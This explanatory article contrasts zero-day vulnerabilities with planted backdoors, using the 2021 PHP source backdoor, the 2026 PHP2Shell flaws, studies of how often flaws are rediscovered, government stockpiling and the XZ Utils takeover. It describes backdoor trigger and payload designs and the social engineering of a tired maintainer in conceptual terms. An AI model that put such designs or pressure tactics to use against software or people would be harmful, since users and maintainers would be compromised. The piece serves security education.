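# Zero-day vulnerabilities and backdoors: how they differ and why the difference matters for software and AI security

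## What a vulnerability, a zero-day and a backdoor are

A zero-day is a weakness that someone has found before the people who could fix it know about it or, in a looser use, before they have released a fix. A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's security that someone added on purpose. A single weakness can be both, because the first term describes who knows about it and the second describes how it got there. PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites, has had serious weaknesses introduced both deliberately and by mistake. An intruder planted one in its source code in 2021, and its developers fixed two accidental ones in 2026.

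### Two incidents in PHP

On 28 March 2021 an unknown person added two commits, or recorded changes, to PHP's official source code, which the project then kept on its own server. The first commit listed Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, as its author, and the second listed Nikita Popov, one of its main developers, though neither man had written them. Git, the program that keeps the records, lets whoever submits a commit enter any name and email address as the author. According to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021), both commits had the description "Fix typo", presumably to make them look trivial.

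The new lines made a PHP server run any code it received in a web request if the request contained the word "zerodium" in a particular place. Zerodium was a company that bought zero-days. The lines were added that morning, despite a note in the code about a supposed sale to Zerodium in mid-2017. PHP's maintainers had their own copies of the project's history and confirmed that nobody had rewritten it.

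Accounts differ on who noticed first. PHP.Watch credits Popov, while Cimpanu (2021), in *Hackers backdoor PHP source code after internal repo hack*, names Michael Voříšek, a Czech software engineer. Popov removed the code and revoked Lerdorf's access. Seven hours later the second commit restored the code under Popov's name, and another maintainer, Levi Morrison, removed it. The incident lasted less than twelve hours, and the code never reached a PHP release. The developers moved the project's main repository to GitHub, required two-factor login for its members there, and delayed the next two releases by two weeks to review the rest of the code. Popov suspected a break-in at the server rather than the theft of one person's account. CNCF's *Compromise of PHP's development team self-hosted Git server*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such attacks, still lists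 the method of entry as unknown.

In the second incident, PHP's developers released four updates on 21 October 2026 to repair two critical vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell. Each could let an outsider with no login run code on somebody else's server, as the 2021 commits would have. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how both worked. In the first, listed as CVE-2026-109618 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, a request used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. In the second, CVE-2026-109619, a fatal error at the wrong moment left PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, and a later request could use that memory after PHP had freed it. The first was more dangerous because, where PHP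 ran inside the Apache web server, an attacker could trigger it under default settings before any of the website's own code had started.

There is no evidence that anyone planted either flaw. They were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a field report from a security firm, traces them from version 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11.

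A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw while fixing a problem that the security firm Quarkslab had found in a 2024 audit. The security team discussed a possible attack but found no practical way to carry one out. It also drafted several repairs, but some would have broken older programs, and others would have opened new ways to crash a server or forced changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the firm Wiz found another way to exploit it on 24 August. The repair became the Foundation's top security priority after the Calif and OpenAI reports.

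The repair still took ten weeks, under an embargo, which is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that just before the embargo ended, rumours spread on social media, Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

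### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to break its security, whether it arose by mistake or by design. The code from 2021 and the mistakes from 2026 both count. Whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends on what someone can do with it, and people may take years to work that out. In 2024, PHP's developers knew of a defect but not of any way to attack it. Calif's report later proved that it had already been a vulnerability.

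An exploit is the input, code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For the 2021 code, it would have been one web request containing the right word, because the person who planted the code built it to be easy to use. PHP2Shell was much harder to exploit. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of reports on the affair, includes a statement by Wiz, about a week after the release, that it knew of no public exploit that worked in full against an arbitrary target. Tsai also summarizes the computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that an attacker has to hit the same "slot" on the server, which is feasible on a dedicated test machine but much harder on a busy one, where every new request disturbs the order. Even so, a researcher's decoy server recorded a successful attack within days of the release, and the firm Dream later reported a campaign that had taken full control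 of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a second exploit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged at the end of October that administrators had largely averted a wave of mass break-ins.

An unknown vulnerability is a flaw in a system that nobody has found yet. It becomes a zero-day when someone finds it and the people who could repair it still don't know about it. The two are easy to confuse because the maintainers are unaware of the flaw in both cases. The difference matters because attackers may already be using a zero-day, while an unknown vulnerability harms nobody until someone finds it.

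A backdoor, as defined above, must be intentional, but it does not need to be clever. PHP.Watch remarked that the 2021 code "wasn't really trying to disguise itself", and its only disguise was a dull description and the use of two other people's names.

News reports also use "backdoor" for a program that an intruder installs on a computer they have broken into so that they can return. The usual technical word for this is an implant. The security company Malwarebytes uses "backdoor" this way in a warning, quoted by Tsai, that an attacker who succeeded with PHP2Shell could steal data, alter a website or "establish a backdoor". That backdoor would be on one victim's server, and the victim's copy of PHP would have reached them exactly as its developers wrote it. In 2021, by contrast, the intruder targeted PHP's source code, and a release built from it would have carried the flaw to everyone who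 installed it. A headline about backdoors on PHP servers could describe either event, and a reader would need to know which before they could tell whether PHP itself was at fault.

### Where the word "zero-day" comes from

"Zero-day" began as a term among people who illegally copied and traded commercial software. They counted the days since a program's official release, and a zero-day copy was one that circulated on or before the release date. Zeltser gives this usual account of the origin in *Disambiguate "Zero-Day" Before Considering Countermeasures*. People got some of those early copies by breaking into the developers' computers. According to the common account, the term was later applied to the security holes that made these thefts possible, and the number came to mean how many days a developer had had to fix a hole.

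A reader comment under Microsoft's 2006 blog post *What is a "zero-day"?* gives a second account of the term's origin. The commenter held that a "zero day exploit" was originally an exploit written on the day a company announced a flaw, by analogy with a program cracked on its day of release. In that sense the flaw was already public, which is nearly the opposite of what most people now mean. Neither account is well documented, but both trace the term to software piracy.

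The post's author was complaining that reporters had called a flaw in Symantec's antivirus program a zero-day after Marc Maiffret, a security researcher, publicly announced it. The author defined a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone had exploited before anyone other than the criminal knew about it, so Maiffret's announcement alone meant the Symantec flaw did not qualify. The author had tried calling a public flaw with no patch a "0.5-day", but admitted that the name had not caught on. The same commenter answered that "zero-day" was slang whose meaning would always vary between groups, and that anyone who wanted precision should use ordinary words such as "unannounced" and "unpatched".

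The commenter was right about usage, since the later definitions Zeltser gathers disagree. The security company FireEye defined zero-day vulnerabilities as flaws that expose users before a patch or workaround exists. Another definition covers exploits against any vulnerability that is "not widely known". The researchers Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras defined a zero-day attack as one on a vulnerability that nobody has disclosed publicly. "Zero-day malware" is malicious software that no detection tool yet recognises, and it need not involve a new vulnerability. Zeltser advises using "zero-day" only as an adjective, so that the writer has to say what the zero-day thing is.

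### Two definitions, tested on PHP2Shell

Two of these senses are the most used today. In the strict sense, a flaw is a zero-day while the vendor, or the maintainers for free software such as PHP, does not know of it. In the looser sense, it is a zero-day until they release a fix. Many flaws are zero-days in both senses when they are first exploited, because the vendor learns of them from the attack, but the two senses classify PHP2Shell differently.

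On 17 October 2026, one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers try, received what Amazon identified as an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. The request came from an anonymised address. PHP's maintainers had known of a working attack for 67 days, and the fix would be publicly released four days later. PHP2Shell was therefore no longer a zero-day in the strict sense, but it was still one in the looser sense, which makes this an attempted zero-day attack. The attempt also counts as one under Bilge and Dumitras's definition, since the details were still under embargo. It does not meet the standard of the 2006 Microsoft post, because Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and the maintainers all knew of the flaw before the first recorded attempt.

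*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) treats that attempt as the start of exploitation. Amazon was more careful in the statement that Tsai reproduces. It did not know how the sender had learned of the flaw, and it could not tell whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system. This uncertainty does not affect whether the flaw was a zero-day, since a flaw can be one without any successful attack. But anyone counting zero-day attacks would have to decide whether to include this one.

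Both definitions have unclear boundaries, and the PHP case falls near each of them. The first is what counts as knowing about a vulnerability. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) dates the maintainers' knowledge to 2024, which is fair in one sense. They knew then that PHP mishandled a shortage of memory and that someone might conceivably exploit this, but not that an outsider could take over a server. If a criminal had worked out the attack in 2025, it would be unclear whether the strict definition applied, because the maintainers knew of the defect but not the danger.

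The looser definition depends on what counts as a fix and for whom. Several distributors of PHP had the patch before 21 October so that their customers could update at once. One of them, Chainguard, shipped it early that morning, before the embargo ended. For some hours, only its customers had a fix, while attackers could study the repaired version to find the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports of exploitation. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that those reports did not hold up. OffSeq did record a request shaped like an exploit about sixteen hours before the release, but its decoys, like Amazon's, could not show whether the request would have succeeded.

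Other users never received a fix, because PHP's developers no longer issue updates for versions older than 8.2. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. OffSeq lists source code repairs for a few of the retired versions, back to 7.4. Taken literally, the term "zero-day" still applies to a server running an even older version, years after the flaw became public, but hardly anyone uses the word that way. The PHP2Shell fix for current versions was also incomplete, and one of the seven new critical repairs reported on 19 November in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) dealt with the gap.

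Two days after the October release, another way to run code through PHP, CVE-2026-115560, became public. It worked only on sites with an unusual combination of settings, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reported that the developers would leave it to a routine release. The next updates came in mid-November, so for almost four weeks the maintainers and the public knew of a flaw that had no patch. This made it a zero-day only in the looser sense. It also didn't meet FireEye's wording, because site owners could work around it by switching off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads, as the maintainers had advised, according to Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

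Which definition is more useful depends on what a person needs to know. People who run websites mainly care whether there is an update to install, so the looser sense suits them. On 17 October they had no update and no warning, even though a few dozen people elsewhere were working on the problem. The strict sense is more useful for judging whether anybody is working on a fix at all. If the maintainers know about the flaw, a fix is probably on its way, however slowly. Otherwise, the flaw will stay open until an attack reveals it or another researcher finds it.

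### Knowledge and intent

These definitions all concern what people know about a flaw or have done with that knowledge, not how the flaw came to exist. "Backdoor" means that someone created the flaw on purpose. The two properties can occur in any combination, and PHP's history includes an example of each.

The least familiar of them comes from PEAR, a system for distributing PHP add-ons. Cimpanu reports that in late 2018 intruders broke into PEAR's official website and put up a backdoored version of its package manager, the program that installs the add-ons. It stayed there for almost six months. Cimpanu does not say outright that PEAR's maintainers were unaware of it, but they presumably were, since they left it on their site.

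| | Unknown to the maintainers | Known to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | PHP2Shell's memory flaw, from 2012 until the first signs of it in 2024 | The same flaw, from Calif's report on 11 August 2026 to the release on 21 October |
| Planted | The backdoored PEAR package manager, for almost six months from late 2018 | The 2021 PHP backdoor, in the hours between its discovery and its removal |

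The PEAR package was both a backdoor and a zero-day, under either definition of a zero-day. Whoever planted the weakness knew about it, but the people who could remove it did not and had issued no fix. Most successful backdoors planted by outsiders must start out this way, since a backdoor seldom lasts long once the maintainers notice it. The 2021 code was in the same position for its first few hours, though it endangered only people who built PHP from the latest source. Some zero-days are not backdoors, such as PHP2Shell, which was a zero-day in the looser sense.

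The columns assume that the maintainers are on the users' side. That assumption failed in the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, which a trusted co-maintainer of the compression software introduced. The rows are simple in these cases because nobody needed a formal test of intent to classify a change that was introduced under a false name and gave access to anyone with the right password.

A flaw can move from left to right across the table, as the memory flaw did, but not between rows. Once the PHP maintainers released a fix for PHP2Shell, it was no longer a zero-day for anyone who installed the fix. Deleting the 2021 backdoor took them minutes, but most of the work remained. They had to find out who had got in, how, and whether the same person had left anything else, and PHP.Watch conceded that nobody could guarantee the rest of the code was clean.

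PHP's maintainers did not know of the memory flaw in the top left cell until 2024, but someone else may have. An attacker who found it in, say, 2016 and used it sparingly would have had good reason to keep quiet. Before 2024, the flaw was either a vulnerability nobody knew about or a zero-day in the strictest sense, and the maintainers could not tell which.

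## How long a zero-day stays secret and who else finds it

An accidental flaw is unknown at first, and what happens next depends on who finds it. CVE-2010-2568, for example, was a mistake in how Windows handled shortcut files that let a specially made shortcut run a program on the victim's computer automatically. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used this flaw and three other zero-days in Microsoft's software.

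### The stages of a flaw

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) lists the stages of a flaw. A programmer introduces it, and the vendor ships it. Attackers find it and start exploiting it. The vendor learns of it, someone discloses it publicly, the vendor releases a patch, and users install the patch until no vulnerable machine is left. The table applies these stages to the shortcut flaw.

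| Stage | The shortcut flaw | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found it | Until February 2008 or earlier | Unknown vulnerability |
| Attackers have it, the vendor is unaware | From then until Microsoft learned of it, apparently in mid-2010 | Zero-day in both the strict and the looser sense |
| The vendor knows, but there is no patch | Until 2 August 2010 | Zero-day in the looser sense only, and from its disclosure on 17 July also a publicly known, unpatched flaw |
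| A patch exists, but some machines lack it | From 2 August 2010 | Known flaw, no longer a zero-day |

Either the vendor or attackers may find a flaw first. If the vendor finds it in its own testing and repairs it before any attacker notices, it is never a zero-day in the strict sense. A vendor may also learn of a flaw before anyone is known to have attacked it, as with PHP2Shell. Outsiders can seldom tell when either side found a flaw, or which found it first. Bilge and Dumitras therefore count a zero-day attack as ending on the day of public disclosure, the one date usually on record.

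### How long attacks run before anyone notices

Bilge and Dumitras, researchers at the security company Symantec, searched its records for past zero-day attacks. Since February 2008, Symantec had logged the program files that consenting customers downloaded on 11 million computers, including malicious files that no antivirus product recognised at the time. The researchers took files that Symantec had since linked to particular flaws and looked up when each had first appeared. If a file was circulating before its flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

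Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. The attack on the shortcut flaw lasted longest, and it may have started even earlier, because the first file exploiting it appeared in the same month that the log began. They treat all their durations as lower bounds. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than a thousand of the computers in the study, which fits the usual view that attackers save zero-days for chosen targets.

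Their method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, mostly because the exploit changed its form from victim to victim, came inside a document or attacked through a web page. It could also find only attacks on flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so the figures leave out any zero-day that was still secret in 2012.

After disclosure, the number of recorded attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Some of that rise may not be real, because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. But the number of different files exploiting the flaws also jumped, which suggests that many more criminals had started using them. A flaw can therefore do most of its damage after disclosure, on machines whose owners are slow to update.

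These figures describe Windows computers between 2008 and 2011, so they are out of date. The best-known current count comes from Google's threat intelligence group. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the looser sense of "zero-day" and includes only flaws that attackers exploited. It lists 90 for 2025, compared with 78 for 2024 and a record 100 for 2023. Almost half of the 2025 cases, 43, were in products for businesses, especially the security and networking devices at the edge of a company's network. Few of those devices can run software that would detect an intruder, so the true number is probably higher.

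The yearly total includes only the zero-days that defenders caught. It can rise because attackers used more of them, because defenders got better at detecting them, or because a single attack combined several flaws. Several of the phone attacks in 2025 chained three or more flaws together to reach one goal, and each flaw counts separately.

### How long a secret exploit lasts

People who keep zero-days for later use rarely let anyone study their collections. In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained one from a private group of researchers, code-named BUSBY, who found flaws and wrote exploits for customers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 exploits from the collection, dating from 2002 to 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public.

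Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stay secret using 127 that had a known starting date and were either still secret or publicly exposed. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the finished lifetimes would have given too low a figure. They instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. Half of the exploits survived for at least 5.07 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8, though this figure depends on extending the survival curve beyond the observed period.

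The researchers looked for features linked to how long a flaw lasted, such as the operating system or whether the source code was public. None made a statistically significant difference, but the sample was small. BUSBY held 13 "immortal" flaws, which would never be fixed because they were in product versions whose makers had stopped issuing updates. Other flaws disappeared unnoticed when the vendor rewrote the code for unrelated reasons.

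Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of a zero-day collection becomes public in a year. They assumed the owner checks it every 365 days and discards any flaws that have become public. The median loss was 5.76% per check. With checks every 90 days, it was 0.87%. The yearly figure, usually rounded to 5.7%, became the study's best-known result, and people on both sides of the argument about government secrecy have used it as the chance that someone else will find a given flaw.

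The headline yearly figure is probably too low for that purpose. If half of a group of exploits are exposed within 5.07 years and the risk is steady, the yearly risk must be about 13%, more than double that figure. Part of the gap probably arises because the yearly calculation included exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaws had disappeared when the code was rewritten, while the survival analysis left them out. Taking the median year also reduces the influence of years when many exploits were exposed.

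### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at the question from the vendors' side. They collected 2,679 reports of serious vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted how many had a second report from a different party. In one typical case, an outside researcher reported a Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011 and a Microsoft employee reported the same one eleven days later.

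Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had at least one independent rediscovery. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records were poor. They listed just one finder for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that two teams had found within days of each other after it had been in the code for years. The paper's first version, in July 2017, gave higher rates for both browsers, partly because it counted some Chrome bugs as rediscovered when Google's automatic testing system had simply reported them twice. The figures here come from the October revision, which removed those duplicates.

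These rates are higher than RAND's 5.7% because the two teams studied different flaws and defined rediscovery differently. Vendors receive reports of many kinds of bug, including fairly easy ones, and often pay for them, which draws many people to the same code. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that would make good exploits, and they may have used other methods to find them. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when any two independent parties found the same flaw, while a BUSBY flaw counted only if somebody outside the group found it and made it public.

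The 12.7% is also not quite a yearly rate, although Herr and colleagues compare it with RAND's as if it were. Once a vendor has patched a flaw, nobody has much reason to report it again, so they could only observe rediscoveries between the first report and the patch. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they saw in Chrome and Android came within about a month. They might have seen more if the patches had taken longer. On the other hand, some second finders may have got the idea of where to look from the first, in which case the discoveries were not independent.

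Neither study measures the overlap that matters most to a government, which is between its own secret collection and a rival's. A rival that finds the same flaw will also keep it secret. Ablon acknowledged this in the slides for a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* and said that ideally researchers would compare several private collections. The shortcut flaw shows that such overlaps happen. Another piece of malicious software had exploited it for more than two years before its disclosure, so at least two attack programs used the same secret flaw, whether or not their makers had found it separately.

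### What a yearly chance adds up to

Suppose others have a probability r of finding a secret flaw in any given year. The chance that it stays hidden is 1 − r for one year and (1 − r)^t for t years, so the chance that someone has found it after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The table uses RAND's yearly figure, the 13% implied by RAND's survival data, and 20%, which is close to the Android rate.

| Yearly chance (r) | Found within 5 years | Time until the odds are even |
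|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | about 12 years |
| 13% | 50% | about 5 years |
| 20% | 67% | about 3 years |

A small difference in r has a large effect over several years, and a larger one for a collection of flaws than for a single flaw. If someone holds 20 flaws, each with an independent 5.7% chance of discovery within a year, there is a 69% chance that someone else will find at least one of them in that time. If the chance for each flaw is 13%, that figure rises to 94%.

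The formula assumes that r is the same every year and for every flaw, and both assumptions are probably false. Other people tend to find the easy flaws early, so those still secret after a few years are harder to find than average. A new technique can then expose old flaws that had seemed unlikely to be found. AI is the obvious candidate, and both rediscovery studies were finished long before it became good at finding bugs.

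AI should raise r in two ways. First, it adds searchers. If the number of equally good, independent searchers doubled, a yearly chance of 5.7% would become about 11%. Second, it makes searchers more alike, because many people now point the same few models at the same popular programs. Herr and colleagues had already noted that two people using the same widely available tool are more likely to find the same thing, though they were writing about older automated tools. The two PHP2Shell reports that reached PHP's developers on the same day, after reviews that used AI, look like an example, but one case isn't enough to estimate a new value for r.

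But r also depends on how many flaws there are to find. If a program has thousands, even a large number of AI searchers may mostly find different ones, and any particular flaw could stay secret for some time. In their forecast for 2026, Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up both attackers' discovery of flaws and vendors' repair of them. Either would shorten the life of a secret flaw, but users are much better off if the vendor fixes the flaw before attackers find it.

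### How governments get zero-days

Instead of planting a backdoor, a government that wants access to other people's computers can employ researchers to look for accidental flaws, or buy flaws that others have found. This avoids the risk of being caught tampering with a product, but anyone else who finds the same flaw can use it too, unlike a keyed backdoor, which works only for the holder of its secret key.

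Bilge and Dumitras put the price of a new vulnerability in 2012 at $5,000 to $250,000. Vulnerabilities in popular systems such as Windows and Apple's iOS were at the upper end. Prices for the hardest targets later rose far higher. Zerodium, the broker named in the 2021 PHP backdoor, advertised millions of dollars for ways into iPhones, and the FBI reportedly spent about $1 million in 2016 on a technique to unlock one. Software companies also pay people who report flaws, but usually much less than buyers who want to exploit those flaws.

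An exploit is information, so a broker still has it after selling it. The buyer can't easily check whether anyone else has bought or found the same flaw. Nine of the exploits in the RAND study came from outside sellers, and those of the nine that became public had lasted less than a year and a half on average. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives a government some reason to prefer its own researchers.

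Many customers now buy a finished service instead. Commercial surveillance vendors sell spyware together with the exploits that install it, so the customer needs no skill in finding flaws. Google identified who was behind 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and linked 18 of those 42 definitely or probably to such vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. It was the first year in which Google linked more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Groups linked to China used at least ten, the most of any state, and financially motivated criminals used nine.

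Theft may also help attackers find zero-days. In 2025, spies whom Google links to China broke into technology companies and took material that may have included source code and internal design documents. Charrier and colleagues think the thieves could use it to look for new flaws in those companies' products.

Governments that know about a flaw can tell the vendor, so that it can write a patch, or keep the flaw secret. In the United States, officials from several agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the flaw's value for spying or police work against the danger to everyone who uses the software. A flaw they keep secret remains a zero-day in the strict sense. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the government disclosed 39 that year but did not reveal how many it had kept,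 so outsiders cannot tell whether it usually discloses the flaws it knows about.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products there to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The same rules forbid people to pass details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Two days is seldom enough to write and test a patch, so officials will often know of a flaw while every user is still exposed to it. Because the vendor knows too, the flaw is a zero-day only in the looser sense, and it will probably not remain one for long. But the state gets a steady supply of such flaws without having to search for, buy or plant them. The ministry can also use the early reports for defence, by warning the operators of important systems.

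### Whether to keep a flaw secret

The argument for keeping flaws secret starts from RAND's low rediscovery rate, for which Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case reporting one protects people very little because an attacker can use another. Or flaws may be so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to discover the same one. Either way, the government would give up a useful source of intelligence for a small gain in safety if it disclosed the flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly concluded that prompt disclosure would have relatively low benefits if the flaws held by the agencies were like BUSBY's. It added that the study measured how often secret flaws become public, which was not quite what worried the critics.

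Ablon and Bogart also give the opposing argument, that any chance of an enemy finding the same flaw may be too much when the consequences are severe. Taken literally, this would rule out keeping any flaw secret, since the chance is never zero. A better version of the argument is that a secret flaw is useful against a limited number of targets but puts everyone who runs the software at risk. For a phone operating system or an encryption library, that can mean hundreds of millions of people who had no say in the decision.

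Theft can also expose a zero-day. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One of the flaws they exposed made possible WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, though they warn against reading much into so small a sample. The theft exposed the other four regardless of how hard they were to find independently.

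How long a government keeps a flaw secret may matter more than whether it does so at all. At a steady rate of 13% a year, a flaw kept secret for 90 days has about a 3% chance of becoming public because someone else finds it, and one kept for five years has about a 50% chance. A fifth of the Android flaws were rediscovered within three months, though many people were hunting for them at once. If AI leads to similarly heavy searching of most widely used software, governments will find it hard to use numbers collected before 2017 to justify keeping flaws in that software secret for years.

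## How a backdoor works and who can use it

Someone who plants a backdoor can decide what a person must know or possess to use it, whereas people who keep an accidental flaw secret can't stop others from finding and using it. Some backdoors work for anyone who reads the code, while others don't work even for an expert who understands every line.

### The four parts of a backdoor

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) divides every backdoor into four parts, all of which it needs to work. The input source is where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection, a keyboard or the computer's clock. The trigger is a test that this input must pass. The payload is what the program then does to get the user past the normal controls. The privileged state is the condition the system ends up in, for example with the user logged in as an administrator.

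One of their examples comes from a D-Link home router. Its owner changes the settings on a web page that asks for a name and password. Every web browser sends a "user agent", a short text that identifies the browser. If this text matched a fixed string in the router's software, the router skipped the login. Read backwards, the string includes "joelbackdoor", so few people would take it for a mistake. The table lists it with the code that an intruder added to PHP in 2021.

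| Part | D-Link router | PHP, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | The network connection that carries the web request | The same |
| Trigger | The user agent equals one fixed string | The request contains "zerodium" in a particular place |
| Payload | The program jumps past the password check | PHP runs the code in the request |
| Privileged state | The visitor counts as a logged-in user | Whatever the visitor's code brings about |

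The D-Link payload is as small as possible, a single jump to the state the owner reaches by entering the right password. Other payloads give an intruder access that no legitimate user has. On a Q-See video recorder, certain built-in passwords opened an alternative control panel with more privileges than the ordinary administrator had. The payload determines how much an intruder can do, but only the trigger limits who can use the backdoor.

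### Who can use it once the code is read

The eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon analyze all have simple triggers. Most check for a fixed password or code word, and a few don't require even that. A Western Digital storage device let in anyone whose browser sent it a small piece of data labeling them an administrator. A fixed password keeps strangers out only until one of them finds it in the device's software, where it is usually readable, or copies it from a recording of an intruder's request. After that, anyone can use the backdoor.

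A programmer can also disguise a backdoor as a bug, for example by writing a login check that copies the name and password into a space too small to hold them. An overlong password then spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully chosen one makes the program jump to the payload. The backdoor is deniable because the code contains no suspicious password, but the programmer can't control who uses it. Anyone who notices the bug and works out an exploit can get in, just as they could if the bug were accidental.

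The maker can regain some control, but this has drawbacks. Thomas and Francillon describe a login program that sends only one particular username to the faulty check, but that username is then a fixed secret in the code and looks deliberate. They also discuss an experiment by the researchers Dennis Andriesse and Herbert Bos, who put a backdoor into the web server Nginx. A malformed request made the server use values left over in its memory and jump to instructions hidden inside other instructions. The processor reads the hidden instructions when it starts at a different byte. An outsider would have to work out this mechanism to use the hidden instructions as intended, but might be able to exploit the same bug in another way with a different malformed request.

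The most exclusive trigger is a secret key. Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys, with a private key that produces signatures and a public key that can only check them. A keyed backdoor contains the public key and activates only when it receives a message signed with the private key. Someone who reads the code can check whether a message is valid but can't create one without the private key, and calculating that key from the public one would require breaking the cryptography.

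### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only their side can exploit. When the National Security Agency (NSA) finds a vulnerability, it tries to judge whether anyone else could find it too, according to *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016). Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes a broader policy of protecting communications against all forms of interception except those so difficult or inaccessible that only the United States can use them. It quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who gave the example of an encryption weakness that required "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. Hayden thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw patched.

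*Nobody but us* (Aitel, 2014), a mailing-list post by a former NSA scientist, lists seven reasons a weakness can be NOBUS, starting with "Keys only we have". Others include traffic that only one agency can collect, equipment that only one target uses, and attacks that need a computer nobody else would bother to build. Most of these advantages depend on what rivals own or care about, and they fade as rivals catch up. Several governments could afford a machine costing several hundred million dollars. Buchanan cites an estimate that such a machine could break one of the widely shared numbers behind much of the world's encryption each year, and that breaking the first would open two-thirds of virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that companies use between offices.

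Calling an ordinary flaw NOBUS means guessing that nobody else will have the skill or luck to find it. The rediscovery rates from vendors and RAND suggest how often that guess will be wrong. Exclusive access can also end through theft, as it did when the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools. The agency had reportedly used one of them, a Windows exploit called ETERNALBLUE, for five years.

A keyed backdoor avoids the rediscovery problem because only someone with the private key can use it. A rival who discovers it cannot get in, as they could through an accidental flaw. They can still expose it, which ends the maker's access, so the yearly chance of rediscovery becomes the chance of losing the backdoor rather than of sharing it. However, a thief who copies the private key gets the same access as the maker. The design also does not protect users from whoever holds the key, whether that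 is their own government or a criminal.

### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ Utils

The best-documented keyed backdoor is the one in XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many Linux systems depend on. In 2021, Lasse Collin was still maintaining the program, unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan won his trust over more than two years. Tan's real identity is still unknown.

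Tan sent a first patch, a harmless settings file, on 29 October 2021, and followed it with others that still look fine. In April 2022, somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A second person, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

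The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in stolen databases. Cox concludes that the complainers were probably fake, invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control. If so, the attackers' most important work was manipulating a tired volunteer, by putting pressure on him and then offering help that seemed to relieve it.

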